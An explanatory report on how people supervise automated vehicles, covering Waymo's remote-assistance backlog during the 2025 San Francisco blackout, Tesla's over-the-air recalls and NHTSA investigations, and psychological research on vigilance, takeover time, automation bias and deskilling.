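On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers and Waymo's software are both supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But in some cases the software also sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had set up these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

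The fullest account is Waymo (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo noticed no serious trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its work of parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

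The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. Some of the stops were in ordinary traffic jams, so the total is best read as an upper limit on the number of long waits for an assistant. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were 829 cars in the area, so this must be the number of stops.

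At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to give the figure, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company published it three weeks later.

City officials describe a worse evening than Waymo does. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing in March that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". If so, the trouble may have started before Waymo noticed it. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

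Waymo can be much quicker when only one car is in the way. During a shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer got into a Waymo, switched off the automated driving with the company's help and drove the car into a garage. Waymo said this took less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's quick fixes, told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the power cut looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This seems mostly right, because each car waited when unsure, as its designers intended. Waiting is a good fallback for a single car on a quiet street, but many cars waiting at intersections in the same part of a city can hold up an ambulance.

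### Why the queue grew

A well-run team of assistants can fail this way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten assistants each take 30 seconds on average to answer a question, so together they can answer 20 a minute.

| Questions per minute | Share of assistants' time in use | Average wait for a free assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (ordinary evening) | 60% | Under 1 second |
| 18 (busy evening) | 90% | About 20 seconds |
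| 30 (power cut) | 100% | Grows by 30 seconds every minute |

The first two waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that questions arrive at random and that some take longer to answer than others. On the ordinary evening, the team's members are idle 40 per cent of the time, so the team looks overstaffed. In the power cut, ten more questions arrive each minute than the team can answer. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait ten minutes.

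The queue also outlasts the surge. If questions then fell back to 12 a minute, the assistants would reduce the backlog by eight a minute and need another 25 minutes to clear it. In reality, a stopped car sends no new questions about the next intersection, which slows the queue's growth, but it may block other cars, which then send questions too.

Cars usually need help at different times for unrelated reasons, so a company can staff for average demand plus a modest margin. During a power cut, many cars need help at once. Photographs of the stalled cars showed some robotaxis blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes in a commentary that someone may have to free particular cars first. Assistants who take questions in order of arrival could spend their time on cars that are still blocked.

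Extra staff would not have solved everything, because the outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection cannot receive an assistant's answer.

### The update after the power cut

In the invented example, Waymo would need at least 16 assistants to stop the queue from growing without limit, and most of the extra six would have little to do on other days. Halving the number of questions would be cheaper. At 15 questions a minute, the original ten assistants could keep up, and the average wait would be about four seconds.

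Waymo's update works mainly in this second way. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer questions about dark signals. It has also set up an alert for sudden jumps in these questions so it can respond sooner. The alert is at least as important as the change to the cars, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

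The update makes the cars faster by taking people out of some decisions. That is worthwhile if the assistants nearly always confirmed what the software would have done anyway, and the software appears to handle most dark signals well, based on the 7,000 crossings. But intersections are unusually disorderly in a blackout. Police directed traffic by hand at some of them that evening, and that kind of situation led to one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls. To judge whether the update is worthwhile, an outsider would need to know how often assistants told a car not to go, but Waymo treats the share of requests that change a car's plan as confidential.

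Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the Senate inquiry that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of robotaxis available, call in more assistants, or move work to another centre. Reducing the number of taxis is an operating restriction triggered by staff workload, so it could work as well for a surge caused by an earthquake or a street festival as for one caused by a power cut. The restriction has to start early, because cars already in traffic keep sending requests to the assistants until they park.

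Waymo's cars caused another jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks and others stopped in traffic lanes, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Slow remote assistance may have played no part. A software update for dark traffic lights probably would not help with a crowd. The mayor has asked California to require companies to prepare for unusual events in advance.

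### What companies told the Senate

Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 to ask how they use remote staff. Their answers on location, delay and remote driving appear below, though some delay figures come from later correspondence with Markey's office. Delay is the time a message takes to travel one way, excluding the time a person needs to think.

| Company | Where the staff work | One-way delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
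|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, which it has used only in training |
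| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to say how many assistants it has on duty. None of them disclosed how often its vehicles need help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo also declined to state its ratio of assistants to vehicles, though its published totals work out to an average of one assistant for every 43 cars.

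An average ratio of remote helpers to cars would not reveal much. Waymo reports that its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves, and it expects to adjust staffing accordingly. This is sensible on ordinary days, but it could leave fewer people to handle a surge. A patch that reduces requests in normal traffic does not prevent a blackout from confusing all the cars at once. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill that would let Washington, DC set ratios of remote operators to vehicles. A limit on how long cars may wait during a simulated blackout would more directly test whether a company can handle a surge.

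### Is advice safer than remote driving?

The companies' main argument is that advising a vehicle is much less dangerous than driving it remotely. A remote driver has to see a hazard and brake in time, so a slow or broken connection can cause a crash. An adviser answers a question while the vehicle's software stays in control. The vehicle can pull over if the connection fails and reject advice that is out of date. Waymo adds that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined its programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide.

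Markey's staff reply that the Austin case casts doubt on the promise that cars will ignore dangerous advice. They ask whether the assistant held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection supplied outdated information, and why the car followed the assistant's answer. They also object to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, who need a local licence but not a US one.

The issues raised in the first two questions are unlikely to explain what happened in Austin. The assistant was in Michigan, where drivers also have to stop for school buses. Waymo's typical delay from its US centres is about a seventh of a second, and the bus had its stop arms out for much longer than that. Moving every assistant to the United States might have other benefits, but the assistant who made this mistake was already there.

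The third question is much harder for the companies to answer. Their argument holds for sudden hazards. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, the car braked without needing or waiting for advice. But the argument does not show that advice is harmless, because a car that acts on a false answer can break a safety rule even if no remote driver touches the controls.

The report's focus on milliseconds also seems misplaced when remote helpers advise a car rather than drive it. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. A message takes 250 milliseconds to travel from the Philippines, so a two-minute wait for a free assistant is 480 times as long.

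Delays of a few hundred milliseconds matter in remote driving. If pictures take 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and the brake command takes as long to return, a car travels 2.7 metres at 10 mph, or over 17 metres at 65 mph, not including the distance covered while the operator reacts. Tesla's staff may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at no more than 10 mph. These limits have kept the risk small but not eliminated it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of Tesla's crash filings with NHTSA describes an incident formally classified as a remote operator collision.

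## Tesla's driver assistance and the drivers who must watch it

Robotaxis are a small part of Tesla's fleet. In millions of its other cars, the driver is the supervisor. Tesla offers two systems that steer, brake and accelerate. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. Despite their names, both are "Level 2" systems in the car industry's classification, so the driver is a human on the loop who must be ready to take over at any moment.

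Tesla can send all these cars new software over the air. In December 2023 it used an update to make drivers pay more attention, which was much harder than using one to fix a camera in 2026.

### A camera fault fixed in a day

On 10 April 2026, Tesla's firmware engineers learned that a company test car running software version 2026.8.6 was slow to show the picture from its rear camera. Some customers already had that version. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), the screen could stay blank for up to 11 seconds if a driver shifted into reverse soon after the car powered up. The delay broke a federal rule on rear visibility.

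Tesla stopped releasing the version that day and began sending out a corrected one on 11 April. It then spent two weeks working out which cars the fault could affect, decided on a recall on 27 April and filed it on 4 May. By then, more than 99.92 per cent of the 218,868 affected cars had the new software, leaving at most about 175 without it. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA made the recall public on 6 May, after the fix had gone out. Tesla knew of 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related to the fault, but of no crashes.

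An engineer can reproduce this fault by starting a car, selecting reverse and timing how long the camera picture takes to appear, and can repeat the test after the fix. If a few cars pass, that is good evidence that the rest will, because they have the same hardware and run the same code. Until the fix arrived, drivers could use their mirrors and look over their shoulders instead.

The 99.92 per cent figure slightly overstates how well patching works. Every car in the recall had recently installed version 2026.8.6, so these cars were online and their owners accepted updates.

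Tesla has also corrected more serious faults this way. In early 2025 it recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose power steering assistance and sent them an update that reduced the electrical and mechanical stress on a circuit board. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, according to another Quartz report (2026).

### The crashes behind the Autopilot recall

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing its path in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation without seeking a recall but criticised how Tesla marketed the system, according to AgriNews (2023). It opened another investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving parked emergency vehicles, and the recall came 28 months later.

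NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been on. It set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were too thin or another driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road.
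- In 111, the driver had turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering without meaning to. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before impact in the 109 crashes where investigators could measure this. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. At 65 mph, five seconds is roughly enough time for a driver to take three seconds to respond and still stop, so even a slow response would probably have prevented more than half of these crashes.

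In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on braking, the driver did not brake or did so less than a second before the crash. These drivers' brake pedals worked, and they usually had enough time to brake, but they were not watching the road closely enough to know that they should.

Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. The car checked for hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers found this easy to fool. Even an honest driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face the road and still "be a million miles away in your head".

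NHTSA collected only crashes, so its sample leaves out every time a driver caught Autopilot's mistake and cannot show that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. The sample does show that when supervision failed, the driver often had plenty of time to react.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on. One difference was that Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the car's path, and a firm enough correction switched the automatic steering off. Other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically, so drivers could stay involved without losing the feature.

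In its recall report, Tesla wrote that it disagreed with this analysis but would recall the cars to resolve the investigation. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles.

### What the Autopilot patch changed

The patch had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering without noticing | An optional setting that also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
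| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic lights or signs |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
| Drivers stop watching later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot |
| Drivers miss the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

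None of these changes improves Autopilot's ability to detect a parked fire engine. They give the driver more warnings and penalties, and rely on the driver to notice the hazard and respond. The first change was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and could turn it off again while driving. Drivers who don't know that they sometimes switch off Autopilot's steering by accident have little reason to look for the setting.

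With the second change, Tesla seems to have missed an opportunity to make Autopilot unavailable outside controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or cross traffic. Its recall report says that Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, is meant for those highways. The patch applied extra checks on other roads, so the software could evidently identify them at least some of the time.

Such a restriction might have prevented one of the fatal crashes that NHTSA describes. In July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The road had cross traffic, so the restriction would have required the driver to steer. It would also have taken away a feature that many owners liked, which may be why Tesla chose stricter checks instead.

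### Did the patch work?

Tesla began sending out the patch on 12 December 2023. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the patch was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency had already found 20 crashes in cars with the patch, and recorded no injuries in any of them: nine frontal crashes, six on slippery roads and five after an accidental override.

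Twenty crashes in four and a half months, or fewer than five a month, could be an improvement. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 17 a month. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had installed the patch, so the rate may have fallen much less, or not at all. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the patch, which would allow a much fairer comparison.

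When the agency's engineers tested patched and unpatched cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began. The patch may do more when the camera can see the driver, but the result is a bad sign for cars without a working camera.

NHTSA also noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the new check that runs after a driver switches on Autopilot. A manufacturer can change an over-the-air remedy after the recall, so a regulator that tests one version may not know how the next will behave.

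Tesla had meanwhile sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why these weren't part of the recall. The updates may prove more useful than the recall's warnings, since drivers have to intervene less often when the car keeps its grip on a wet road.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90 per cent of the cars had the patch by the first quarterly count in 2024, and 98.8 per cent by the end of 2025. But NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the patch worked, more than two and a half years after opening the query.

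### Why attention is harder to patch than code

The camera patch replaced faulty software, and every car that installed it should have behaved the same way. But the effect of the Autopilot patch depends on how some two million drivers react to it. One driver may look up when a larger warning appears, while another may learn how long they can look away before it does. A driver who has dismissed the same warning many times may hardly notice it.

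Whether such a patch has worked is also much harder to tell. Tesla can time a camera in minutes, but it can judge a driver's attention only roughly, from force on the steering wheel and the direction of the driver's eyes. Crashes are a better measure of safety, but they take months to accumulate and depend on traffic, weather and how much people use the system.

A suspension is the part of the remedy that software enforces most directly, because a driver cannot misuse Autopilot during a week when it won't switch on. But it takes effect only after the car has detected misuse by that driver several times, and the drivers in the crashes NHTSA examined had met the old criteria.

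### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

FSD does more of the driving than Autopilot, so its drivers have even more reason to relax. By March 2026, NHTSA had three open inquiries into FSD, according to Electrek.

The most advanced of them concerns poor visibility. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 in favour of cameras alone, and added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in which the software seems to have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the poor conditions or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. The agency is examining whether six more crashes are related, Just Auto reports.

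A driver can see fog or low sun but cannot tell whether the software still detects the car ahead. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, states that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to step in. The agency asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognise such conditions, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long it waits before handing over control. With those figures, investigators could calculate how much time a driver has to take over. The agency also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a term the company often uses in internal documents about performance in these conditions.

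Tesla was much slower to correct this problem than the one with the camera. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning software the next day, seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it.

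In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, this one into Teslas that break traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) puts the number of vehicles at about 2.9 million. According to Reuters (2025), the agency had 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time to answer the agency's questions, in a request that NHTSA (2026) published, because its keyword search had returned many unrelated records and staff still had to read 8,313 of them by hand. Tesla can patch millions of cars very quickly, but it first has to find the incidents that show what needs patching.

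The third inquiry is an audit that NHTSA (2025) opened because Tesla submitted some crash reports well after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

Reports of fatal crashes continued in the autumn of 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed a man. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report on three other fatal crashes. In two more, a Tesla had stopped on a freeway, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. In one, in Mesa, Arizona, a pickup truck hit the car from behind just after 3 a.m.

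Tesla confirmed in its reports that a system was engaged in these crashes, but this does not prove that the system caused them. In the two freeway cases, Tesla had the crash description and software version redacted as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which system the car was using, Autopilot or FSD. They also cannot tell whether it had a particular patch, which makes it almost impossible to judge Tesla's fixes from public crash reports.

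### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla argues that its cars are much safer with FSD on. According to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senators Markey and Blumenthal, Tesla's chief financial officer has called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk has shown a chart with the claim "85% less crashes" (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

Supervision does not have to be perfect. If the software prevents more crashes than driver inattention causes, people are safer using it, and NHTSA's crash evidence cannot rule this out. Tesla can also cite the Netherlands, which approved FSD for use with a supervising driver in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment.

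The number of Tesla crashes is also weak evidence against the company. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the industry's driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 in all, according to Electrek. But Electrek also believes Tesla drivers cover more miles with such systems than any other maker's drivers do. Tesla's cars also report many crashes automatically, while most other makers rely on customer complaints, though NHTSA thinks this explains only part of the difference.

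The senators object to the size of the claimed benefit. Tesla compared crashes in its own fleet that set off an airbag with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones. If, hypothetically, half of towed vehicles had a deployed airbag, a fleet of average safety would look twice as safe as average, and an apparent tenfold advantage would really be fivefold.

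Tesla also compares its cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. NHTSA closely studied 55 crashes that followed an accidental override of Autopilot. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds after the override, so a five-second limit could have missed about a fifth of the 55.

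Finally, some crashes never enter Tesla's data because the car has no mobile signal or the impact destroys its antenna. All four problems make FSD look safer than it is. Corrected figures could still show that it is safer than the average driver, but the tenfold figure deserves little trust. A better estimate would need data on how many miles Tesla's cars drive, which federal rules do not require the company to report.

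Even an accurate crash figure would measure the software and an attentive driver working together. It would not show how many crashes the software would have without the driver, which is what matters for a robotaxi.

### Robotaxis without a steering wheel

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi had 3 more crashes, now 7 total* counted seven reported crashes that year, all with a supervisor on board whose job was to prevent them. Tesla said the fleet had driven 250,000 miles by early November, which works out to roughly one crash every 36,000 miles. This rate is not comparable with ordinary accident statistics, because companies must also report minor bumps and crashes that other drivers cause.

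On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the cars have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a person on board cannot take over in the usual way. Tesla's low-speed remote driving would not help in a sudden emergency.

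In October the agency also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes, so the evidence is still limited. If the allegation is true, a patch should work well, because engineers can compare a car's speed with the posted limit and test the fix without relying on anyone to pay attention. Until Tesla installed the patch, though, a passenger who noticed a Cybercab speeding past a school could not brake, because the car has no brake pedal.

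## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Tesla's Autopilot patch could work only if drivers watched the road more closely. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how closely and for how long people can watch.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens on long flights. The operators were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried it out.

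Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step per second, and report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, says there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every 100 steps. After half an hour the volunteers' accuracy had dropped by about 10 per cent, and it continued to fall, but more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session. Those who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely.

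Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes, so shorter shifts would reduce it but not remove it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. In the vast majority of these conditions, people got worse at telling the signal from everything else. The average effect size was 0.71, which is medium to large by the usual convention.

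Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that the reason tired watchers miss signals is still in dispute after 75 years. Watchers may lose some of their ability to recognise a signal, become more reluctant to report one when in doubt, or stop looking. The cause matters to employers because a clearer display might help someone who can't recognise the signal but does nothing for someone who isn't looking at the display.

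Newer experiments find the same decline in other tasks. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a study in which 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with ten changes to spot in each half-hour. They took longer to notice the changes as the session went on. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute online test in which they had to press a key for every digit except 3, which came up about 5 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by 6.9 per cent between the first third of the test and the last, and it fell most in students whose minds wandered more as the test went on. However, holding back a key press differs somewhat from spotting a hazard, and Klein and Feltmate cite a warning that this test may be too easy to count as a test of vigilance.

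Experiments on driving come closer to what a Tesla owner does. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation might miss. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected. They also found the work demanding and stressful. Eric Greenlee, who led a later experiment, said that drivers were not staying alert as they need to, and that this "gets worse as time passes" (Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019)).

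Manual drivers get tired too, so the useful comparison is between driving and supervising. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, made this comparison on real roads with a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Drivers responded to a detection task at intervals, and their responses deteriorated more with the automation on than when they drove themselves. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had slept as usual felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and nodded off more often when supervising a self-driving vehicle than when driving.

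This on-road evidence matters because the classic experiments are a poor model of driving. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the tasks in the famous vigilance studies and those in experiments on drivers, and major differences between simulator and road experiments. Drivers have scenery, traffic and a personal interest in not crashing, all of which should help. But laboratory signals are far more common than real failures. Mackworth's volunteers had to spot a skip every 100 seconds on average, while the supervisor of a good driving system may wait months for a serious mistake. The National Academies note that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so laboratory experiments may understate the problem for very reliable machines.

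### How long it takes to take over

A supervisor who is watching still needs time to act. Takeover time runs from a warning, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). A car at 65 mph travels 79 metres in that time. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20.

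Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of this spread by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looking for correlations across all the experiments, and combining both approaches in one statistical model. All three methods gave the same main results. Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a visual task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning included a sound or vibration and not only a picture. Age made no consistent difference.

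The effect of urgency makes the average hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which reported how long drivers took when experimenters gave them different amounts of time:

| Time available | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
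| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers take longer to take control when they have more time. A short takeover time may mean that the driver was ready, or that the driver had to grab the wheel. The 20-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so nobody needed to hurry.

Drivers can take control of an automated car before they understand what is happening on the road. Dutch researchers had 50 people play a game on a tablet in a simulated automated car, then told them to take over near places where a hazard might develop. Drivers with four seconds' warning looked at 29 per cent of these places. Drivers with six seconds looked at 47 per cent, so they missed more than half even though they were in control of the car by then.

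Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after their first response. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, which covers 540 takeovers, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.9 seconds to regain control. The slowest took more than 21 seconds to regain control after pressing the button. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers reacted faster in more urgent situations, but they handled the car more roughly and took longer to complete the whole takeover.

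Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis used average takeover times, while collisions come from unusually slow drivers. If a carmaker allowed exactly the average time, a large share of drivers would take over too late. Reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and that about ten is adequate.

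Almost all of these studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the literature. The manufacturers' cases probably involved test drivers who were paid to watch the road and expected trouble, whereas many simulator participants were busy with a phone or a game. The difference therefore doesn't show that drivers on real roads are twice as fast.

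Real cars may also give much less warning than simulated ones. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two production cars, including in situations where the car drifted out of its lane. One car issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A test driver with the manufacturers' average time would have reacted too late, so anyone supervising these cars would have to notice the drift before the warning.

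### Accepting a wrong answer

In the takeover experiments, the machine stops working or signals that it needs help. Supervision is harder when the machine gives a wrong answer and carries on as usual. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. Student volunteers did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer that also monitored the gauges and recommended actions, which were usually, but not always, right.

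The students without the computer monitored better. Those who had it tended to miss events that it did not flag. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and the gauges, which they had been told were completely reliable. They had the information they needed in front of them, as did the remote assistant in Austin who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Because the volunteers were students, not pilots, their error rates may not apply directly to a cockpit.

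Despite this result, people can still do better with such aids than without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working alone catches 90 per cent of faults. An aid flags 95 per cent of them, and the person then catches every flagged fault but only half of the rest, for a total of 97.5 per cent. If a patch improves the aid so that it flags 99 per cent, and the person relaxes and catches only a fifth of the rest, the total rises to 99.2 per cent. The total improves both times, but the person's own contribution falls from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2, and the person now misses most of the faults that the developer kept a person there to catch.

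Explaining the machine's answer seems to be a weak remedy. In *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions and can even increase misplaced trust among inexperienced users. They found it more promising to make users do some checking themselves, but this takes time, and employers usually buy the machine to save time.

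### Losing the skill to step in

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about the people who run industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails. An operator who seldom controls the plant by hand gets out of practice, yet taking over requires more skill than before because the plant is likely to be in an unusual state.

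For decades there was little direct evidence of how people perform without AI after getting used to it. Some now comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured this directly in doctors. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

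That drop is perhaps suspiciously large for such a short time. The researchers did not assign examinations to AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones, and other things may have changed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but adjusting for the kinds of patients they saw removed almost all of that difference.

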